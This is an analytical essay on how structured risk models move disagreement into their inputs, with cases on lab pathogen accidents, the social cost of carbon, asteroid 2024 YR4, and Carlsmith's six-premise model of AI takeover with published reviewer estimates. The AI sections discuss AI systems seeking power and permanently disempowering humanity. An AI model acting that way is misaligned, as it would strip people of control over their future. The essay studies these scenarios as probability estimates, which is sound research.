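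The first input came from accident records. American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Outbreak models gave a 5% to 60% chance of worldwide spread. To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people, the same share as in past pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

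For each year that one laboratory does such work, they estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. The article puts the death toll of the smallest pandemic at 2 million, but its inputs imply about 17 million (24% × 7 billion × 1%), which is also the number needed to reach 2,000 expected deaths. Readers can catch this error only because the article lists its inputs.

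Even the infection rate depended on the choice of records. At one US government institute, workers had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have about a 10% chance of an infection each year, 50 times the first figure.

*Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) used the same chain with different inputs. Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did experiments of this kind, argued that average accident rates ignored the laboratory's precautions. The table converts Fouchier's per-worker figures to a laboratory with ten workers and divides up the gap by logarithms, as for assessors A and B.

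| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, and counting by worker | 14 | Accident records | 15% |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption | 13% |
| Vaccinating workers | 3 | Clinical studies | 6% |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Clinical studies | 9% |
| Infected workers giving off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with studies cited | 26% |
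| Quarantine | 100 | Assumed drop from 100 contacts to one or none | 26% |
| Viruses adapted to ferrets spreading less well in people | 2 | Assumption | 4% |
| All changes together | 40 million | | 100% |

(The factors and shares are rounded.)

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work at a single laboratory. Fouchier expected an infection to spread less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk "negligible". He did not estimate the number of deaths but thought Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for it was unrealistic.

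Four of the changes, the factors of 10, 100, 100 and 2, were largely assumptions. Together they divide the risk by 200,000. Without them, the two estimates would have differed by a factor of about 200.

### The replies

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and disputed both factors of 100. From clinical data, they estimated that drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure, and in most past laboratory infections nobody could identify a direct cause. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had moved material out of containment because they thought it was safer than it was, and precautions in the first laboratory can't protect people in the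 next one. Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice, since many of the workers in the accident records would already have had vaccines and prompt treatment.

The two sides read the same accident records differently. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate for viruses below one infection in the whole period. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to 3/2,044, or about 0.15% a year, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no infections. The records therefore could not rule out a rate close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had originally used.

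Another objection was that Fouchier could not consistently use a low number for the danger without accepting a low number for one of the benefits. The experiments were meant partly to show which natural viruses might start a pandemic. If three out of four viruses adapted to ferrets turned out to be weak in people, the risk would be a quarter as large, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. This argument supports the view that a shared method narrows disagreement, because it constrains an input that nobody had measured.

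Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, tried accepting one of Fouchier's inputs. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, took Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years:

chance of at least one infection = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(30 × 10) = 0.0003

With a 10% chance of worldwide spread and 140 million deaths, this gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Fouchier put the chance of spread at about 1 in 100,000, which would reduce the total to 0.4 deaths. The two agreed on the infection rate, but their estimates still differed 10,000-fold.

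Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%, and that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work. But Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. Fouchier did not publish a revised estimate, so we cannot tell how much these concessions narrowed the gap. Replacing one factor of 100 with 8 would have cut the gap from 40 million to about 3 million.

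The government then paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the funding pause. If Gryphon's figures are divided by 15 to give a risk per laboratory, the highest is just below Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest, and the lowest is more than 40,000 times Fouchier's highest. The comparison is rough, because Gryphon may have assumed a different number of laboratories, but no plausible number would bring its range near Fouchier's.

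An outside assessor can therefore discredit an extreme estimate without settling what the inputs should be. Gryphon's own range still spans a factor of 50. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Gryphon staff members Ritterson and Casagrande later called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

All the disputed inputs in the pathogen case were factual. For example, someone could in principle measure how infectious a vaccinated worker is. The American dispute over the social cost of carbon was only partly about facts.

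The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to judge whether limits on emissions are worth their cost. The formula is:

social cost = sum over future years of (extra damage in year t) / (1 + discount rate)^t

The discount rate makes later damage count for less. A $1 million loss 100 years from now counts as about $52,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $1,150 at 7%.

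In 2010, a group of federal agencies under President Obama adopted three economic models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. Each converts emissions into warming and warming into economic losses. The first Trump administration kept the models but counted only damage inside the United States and added a 7% discount rate. In 2021, the Biden administration went back to the earlier figures, adjusted for inflation. The table shows values for a tonne emitted in 2020.

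| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 3% | $7 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 7% | $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 5% | $14 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $76 |

(The first three values are in 2018 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars.)

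Ignoring damage abroad divided the Obama administration's figure by about seven, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% divided it by about seven again. A rule that cost $20 for each tonne of emissions it prevented would have been worth its cost under Obama but not under Trump, although both administrations used the same models of the climate and the economy.

In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the figure to $190, using newer models and a 2% discount rate. At 2.5%, the new models gave $120, compared with $76 from the old ones. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the rise from $51 came from the newer models and the rest from cutting the rate from 3% to 2%.

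### Which inputs evidence could settle

How much warming a tonne causes, how much harm that warming does, and how much of the harm falls on the United States are factual questions. Whether an American agency should count the harm to other countries is mostly a question of values. Supporters of the narrow count say that Americans pay for the rules, so the benefits to Americans are what matter. Supporters of the wide count say that emissions harm people everywhere, and that other countries will cut their emissions if the United States counts the harm to them, which would benefit Americans. Evidence could bear on that last claim, because it is about how governments behave.

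The discount rate mixes the two kinds of input. Economists often break it down with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = impatience + (weight on inequality × growth rate)

Growth is a forecast that can eventually be checked. The weight on inequality reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, which affects the discount rate because people in a growing economy will be richer later. Impatience is how much less a person's welfare counts just because that person lives later. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth and give inequality a weight of 1. If the first sets impatience at zero and the second at 1%, their discount rates are 2% and 3%, and the first values a loss a century from now 2.7 times as highly as the second. Observing the economy can't show which of them is right about how much future generations' welfare should count.

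Some economists prefer to take the discount rate from financial markets. The 7% rate was an estimate of the average return on private investment, and the EPA partly justified its 2% rate by pointing to the fall in interest rates. Those returns can be measured, but someone still has to decide which one should be used to discount harm to people not yet born.

The second Trump administration went beyond changing inputs. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies, withdrew its estimates and directed the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly required it. An agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculation values it at zero, so the spread between administrations, measured as a ratio, is no longer finite.

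The rollback of climate rules continued in 2026. In September, the EPA revoked limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, arguing that these emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution (Gross, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*, 2026). In October, the administration announced it would rescind a 2024 rule on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, 2026).

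### An asteroid that two agencies tracked

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Analysts estimate the chance of impact by fitting orbits to the sightings and projecting them forward. Every sighting has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit Earth, with more weight on those that fit better.

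NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a third service, NEODyS, each ran this calculation on observations that astronomers had pooled. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months. The table shows what the two agencies reported in early 2025.

| Date | NASA | ESA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
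| 29 January | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% | 1.1 |
| 20–21 February | 0.28% | 0.16% | 1.8 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1.0 |

The January figures come from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notice *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), and the last row comes from its *Final Notification* (2025). The peaks come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and ESA (2025). Digital Trends (2025) reported both figures for 20–21 February.

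New observations changed both agencies' estimates far more than the two estimates ever differed from each other. NASA's estimate fell by a factor of nearly 800 in six days. A full moon had stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and Micheli and colleagues attribute the drop to the large telescopes that found the asteroid again afterwards.

ESA had explained that it was normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise before it fell. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions form a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better data might shorten the line to 30 Earth widths, which raises the chance to about 3% if Earth is still on it. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

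Analysts who share observations must still judge how far to trust each one. Vavilov, Liu and colleagues tested how this choice affects the result in *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026), using observations up to 18 February. When they discarded sightings that fitted badly, the usual weights gave a 2.3% chance of impact and their revised weights gave 0.02%. When they kept every sighting, the figures were 2.6% and 4.5%. The highest result is 240 times the lowest, slightly more than the gap between A and B. The agencies probably agreed so closely because they not only shared the data but also treated it in similar ways.

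More data soon made the choice of weights unimportant. With all the observations from 2025, the two sets of weights gave chances of 2.5% and 3.7% that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead. In February 2026, the James Webb Space Telescope measured eight more positions. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) concludes that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres and will not hit Earth in the next 100 years.

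### Measurement, feedback and values

Astronomers could rule out wrong orbits before 2032 by checking them against new observations on every clear night. Laboratory accidents give much slower feedback. If the annual chance of causing a pandemic is 0.1% per laboratory, 30 laboratories can work for ten years and still have a 74% chance of causing none. On Fouchier's figures, that chance is almost exactly 100%. A decade without a pandemic from these laboratories is therefore only about 1.35 times as likely on Fouchier's figures as on the 0.1% estimate, which is far too little evidence to settle a 40-million-fold disagreement.

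Negotiators can settle value choices, even though feedback can't. Governments could agree to use a 3% discount rate without anyone changing their mind about future generations, although the American figures show how easily a new government can undo such a choice. It wouldn't make sense to settle a factual input this way, because agreeing on a figure for how well quarantine works wouldn't make the figure accurate.

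An estimate of AI catastrophe risk contains all of these kinds of input. Developers can measure some of what their systems can do, and new results arrive often. Whether AI systems would try to take lasting control and whether safeguards would stop them are factual questions. Like Fouchier's factors of 100, they have a large effect on the answer, and nobody has measured them directly. Governments make value judgments when they decide what counts as a catastrophe, how cautious to be where data are missing, and how much risk to tolerate. The discount rate matters only when they weigh the cost of a safeguard against future harm.

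## What happens when many people fill in the same model of AI takeover

Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier multiplied probabilities for the same chain of steps and got answers 40 million times apart. Between 2021 and 2023, more than 30 people similarly filled in a model of AI takeover, and most of them gave a number for every step. Their answers are the most direct test so far of whether a shared structure brings estimates of AI catastrophe risk closer together.

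### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the worry that AI systems will try to take power from people because power helps with almost any objective. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

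The argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
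| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The result is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. Incentives might be weak if collections of specialised systems could do most of the work. Alignment looks difficult because developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their objectives, though training strongly against power-seeking might help a lot. A disaster causing $1 trillion in damage is far from certain to lead to disempowerment, because that is only about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and people might then bring the systems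 under control.

Carlsmith has little confidence in the precise numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, a 400-fold range from one person using one model. The 5% is also a lower bound, because a takeover could happen without all six premises being true, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to account for this. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which judgement had changed.

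### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published 12 of the responses, mostly from philosophers and AI safety researchers, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
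|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
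| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

(Soares used a shorter version of the argument. The overall figures are the reviewers' own and don't always equal the product.)

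The highest result is about 3.9 million times the lowest. Without the two lowest results, the highest is about 190 times the lowest remaining one, close to the 213-fold difference between assessors A and B.

The logarithm rule shows where the gaps come from. The table compares Kokotajlo, whose result was the highest among those who answered all six questions, with Thorstad and with Garfinkel.

| Premise | Kokotajlo / Thorstad | Share of gap | Kokotajlo / Garfinkel | Share of gap |
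|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.03 | 0% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Incentives | 4.5 | 10% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 750 | 46% | 5 | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 3 | 8% | 1.8 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 36% | 3.2 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 0% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Product | 2 million | 100% | 108 | 100% |

(Shares may not sum exactly because of rounding.)

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 82% of the gap with Thorstad and 59% of the gap with Garfinkel. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that people would lose power permanently. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. A and B differed most on much the same two questions.

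Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for very different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but very likely to cause a major disaster if people built and used them despite the alignment problem. The engineer expected the systems to arrive but thought people would learn from early warnings and prevent such a disaster.

If progress in AI persuaded both to put the timelines step at 90%, Wallace's result would rise to about 15% and the engineer's would stay at 2%. Agreeing on one step can therefore widen the gap between final estimates, if disagreement on that step had been offsetting disagreement on others. Someone who saw only the two final figures could not have predicted this.

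### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians.

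| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but their overall risk estimate was lower because they expected people to prevent or contain the damage. About a quarter of the gap comes from the last premise, that a future in which AI systems hold power would be a bad one. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, so a better forecasting record doesn't help much in answering it.

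The exercise changed Carlsmith's view only a little. Carlsmith found the superforecasters' written arguments mostly unpersuasive, was unsure how far their skill extends to events decades away, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight each consideration deserves, and that this is harder to argue about than which considerations matter.

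### What the shared model achieved

The model was useful for finding where people disagree. Before these exercises, an observer could have known that Kokotajlo was far more worried than Garfinkel, but not that they disagree much more about whether alignment is hard than about incentives.

There is little sign that using the same model narrowed the range of the reviewers' estimates. Nobody recorded their estimates before they read Carlsmith's draft report, so some narrowing may have gone unseen. Any narrowing might also have come from copying, because the draft included Carlsmith's numbers. Nine of the 59 exact figures that reviewers gave for the six premises are identical to his, and Aschenbrenner's match on three premises in a row.

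Some of the remaining spread comes from people understanding the question differently. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". One superforecaster gave two forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares openly replaced the definition of APS systems with a broader concept of dangerous AI. Governments could write tighter definitions, but these would not close the gap between Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty and Soares's 95%. The evidence on the width of the range favours the view that a shared method moves disagreement into the inputs.

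### Whether long chains push estimates down

Soares also objected to the form of the model, and thought even 77% was probably too low because of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains the objection with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying these gives at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%.

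Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can give too low an estimate for several reasons. People find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier stages had really happened. For example, someone who had watched Trump win four times would think differently about the fifth. People also avoid probabilities near 100%. Suppose someone thinks, after careful consideration, that an event is 90% likely. If it depends on six equally likely steps, each must have a probability of about 98.3%. If they cautiously give each step 90% instead, the product is only 53%. An event may also have routes that skip a stage, and a sceptic can always think of another stage to add. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of catastrophe, calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

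Carlsmith replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that stating only the conclusion can hide this. A bias in one estimation method doesn't make another method better. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But the check is weak, because Carlsmith already knew the earlier answer and was trying to be consistent. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method because it makes forecasters think through the steps when they would otherwise have little to go on.

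*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the opposite mistake is also possible. An analyst who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and assigns each a 10% chance gets a total risk of 65%. If each route has only a 2% chance, the total should be 18%.

Some people gave both an estimate built from the premises and an overall estimate, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. The last row comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), which surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk.

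| Who answered | Multiplying the premises | Overall estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |
| Bates's respondents (averages) | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |

The overall estimate is higher each time, as the objection predicts. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because an overall estimate can include routes that the premises leave out. Multiplying medians may also explain part of the superforecasters' gap, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product. Even a fivefold gap is small compared with the reviewers' estimates, which differ by a factor of up to 3.9 million. The fallacy could matter a great deal to a government whose limit lies between 0.2% and 1%, but it can't explain why the reviewers disagree.

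### Uncertain inputs and the choice of mean

Bates accepted the chain of premises but objected to putting a single number on each step. The survey replaced the 2070 deadline with the condition that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It also included a premise that nobody would deliberately order the AI to do something catastrophic.

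The product was 29.6% for the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts and 18.7% for the whole group. Bates attributes almost all of this difference to the disempowerment premise, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%, but by the logarithm rule that premise accounts for just over 60% of the difference.

For the main analysis, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, roughly a twelfth of the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the average answers. A government with a risk limit of 5% could approve or forbid the same technology, depending on which of these two figures it used.

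A two-step example shows why the figures differ. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as for two steps at 50% each, but their median and geometric mean are both 9%. One low probability is enough to make the product low, so the risk is fairly low in most possible cases and very high in a few.

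Bates used a geometric mean, and critics replied that this is the wrong average for someone deciding how to act. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two other coins to throw, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two chances don't add up to 100%.

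Bates answered that the 1.6% was a geometric mean of odds, not of probabilities. The odds of heads are 99 to 1 for one coin and 1 to 99 for the other, so their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%. This answers the example, but the objection still applies to other pairs of coins. If the coins land heads 49% and 1% of the time, the true chance of heads is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Someone offered a bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails should accept, since it gains $5 on average. If they used the 9% figure, they would expect to lose about $11 on average.

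There are reasonable arguments for combining several people's forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, and Bates was working with people's opinions. But a government weighing the cost of a safeguard is in the gambler's position and needs the arithmetic mean. Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average, and recommended finding out whether our world is one of the safe or dangerous ones.

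*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why uncertainty about the inputs doesn't by itself make the world safer. For two uncertain inputs x and y:

mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much the inputs rise and fall together. If they are independent, it is zero, and greater uncertainty about each input lowers the median of the product but leaves the mean unchanged. With Carlsmith's figures, the added uncertainty lowered the median from 5% to about 0.75%.

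Stating the argument the other way round reverses the effect. Suppose catastrophe happens unless two safeguards both hold, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of holding. The mean risk is 75%, but the median is 91%, so uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous.

Drawing each answer from a different respondent also treats the inputs as independent. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect people to lose control, and the random draws don't preserve that relationship. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated.

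### Letting alignment come first

In a later essay, Bates argued that researchers had spent too much effort on the inputs and too little on the structure. Carlsmith's chain does not account for when someone solves the alignment problem. Bates rebuilt the model so that the outcome depends on whether AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war comes first.

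The dates came from the earlier survey. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first. Bates kept the probability of each step at its average and drew the dates at random, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

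Some of that reduction is less comforting than it sounds, because in some runs another disaster happened first. The model also assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step and that the solution removes all the risk. Bates doesn't claim that the model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. But it does show that two governments could agree on every probability in Carlsmith's chain and still reach risk estimates that differ by a third, because they disagree about the order of events.

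A more radical change is to start from the ways humanity might survive, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call "survival stories". In one story, people succeed in aligning extremely powerful AI systems with human values, so the systems do not destroy humanity. Assessors who use this structure have to ask how each story could fail, which may lead them to dangers that Carlsmith's premises leave out. However, their answers are hard to compare with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, because the two structures use different steps.

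### An interactive version

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* accompanied an online version of Carlsmith's model, built as part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. Users set the six probabilities with sliders and compare their results with the reviewers'. They can also add uncertainty to each input, or give more weight to reviewers they trust. Another setting lets them include broader arguments, such as the comparison with humans displacing other species, and choose how much weight these get relative to Carlsmith's premises. People who agree on all six probabilities can still disagree about the weights.

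Ten of the reviewers gave exact figures for each premise, and their summary estimate depends on how those figures are combined. The median of their overall results is about 2.8%, but multiplying their median answers for each premise gives about 10%.

The developers hoped the tool would help people argue about specific assumptions instead of dismissing one another as "doomers" or "accelerationists". Their precedent was a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California, which had deadlocked environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies for decades. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, and the state legislature wrote it into law.

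*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents this as evidence that models can limit the influence of advocacy. The case is encouraging, but the organisations agreed on a plan, which they could do without agreeing on every probability. They were also deciding about platforms that engineers and marine biologists could inspect, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers were estimating how people would respond to AI systems that nobody had yet built.

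## Whether people with different priors converge when they share evidence

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers wrote their answers separately. Pooling what they knew and arguing about it might have brought their answers closer, but mainly if they disagreed because they had seen different evidence. Discussion does less to bring together people who have seen the same evidence but started from different priors. Probability theory shows how much less, and two experiments have tested how much people with opposing views of AI risk change their minds.

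### Bayes's rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Written with odds, Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a finding. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio multiply their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes.

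In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptical group's estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. These are odds of about 0.0012 and 0.25, which differ by a factor of 208. The table shows what each group would estimate if both accepted the same evidence.

| Strength of the evidence | Sceptical group | Concerned group | Ratio of probabilities | Gap in percentage points |
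|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 against catastrophe | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 208 | 0.25 |
| No new evidence | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| 100 to 1 for catastrophe | 10.7% | 96% | 9 | 85 |
| 10,000 to 1 for catastrophe | 92% | 99.96% | 1.1 | 8 |

The groups' odds differ by a factor of 208 in every row. Overwhelming evidence of danger would still bring their estimates close together, because no probability can exceed 100%. Moderately strong evidence of danger would shrink the ratio between their estimates but widen the gap in percentage points. Reassuring evidence would slightly increase the ratio, and one group's estimate would still be above a tolerable level of 0.1% while the other's would be below it.

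All this assumes that the two groups agree on the likelihood ratio, which they may not. Suppose an AI system passes a safety test. The sceptical group thinks a pass is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The concerned group thinks a dangerous system would pass anyway, so the pass does not change its estimate. The ratio between their odds would then grow from 208 to about 2,080, although both groups saw the same result and reasoned correctly.

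### Two theorems about agreement

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under three conditions, two people with different priors can each be certain that their predictions of later observations will become almost identical. They must see the same endless series of observations, they must revise their views by Bayes's rule, and neither may give zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Assessors A and B were in this position when they watched the same trials of a safeguard, and 100 trials reduced the difference between them from a factor of 7 to a factor of 1.2.

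The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, however. Suppose the world is heading for catastrophe, and each year brings one new finding that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptical group's estimate would take ten years to rise from 0.12% to 55%, and the catastrophe might happen before then. The theorem also covers only what people can observe. A and B could eventually agree about every future test result and still disagree about how a system would behave in a situation that never arises.

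In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that doesn't need a long series of observations but assumes more about the people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that rational people with identical priors can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

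Suppose two people both give a claim a 50% chance, or odds of 1. One privately sees evidence that favors the claim 4 to 1 and moves to 80%. The other sees separate evidence of 2 to 1 against it and moves to 33%. When they announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows the other's starting point. Both then multiply 1 × 4 × 1/2, get odds of 2 and arrive at 67%.

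People who start with different priors won't necessarily converge by sharing their estimates. Someone who hears an estimate of 0.12% can't tell whether the speaker has seen strong reassuring evidence or started with a low prior. If the speaker only started with a low prior, the listener has learned nothing about AI and has no reason to change their own estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic. They add that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. Honest estimates would be especially hard to get between governments, since each might gain from overstating or understating the risk.

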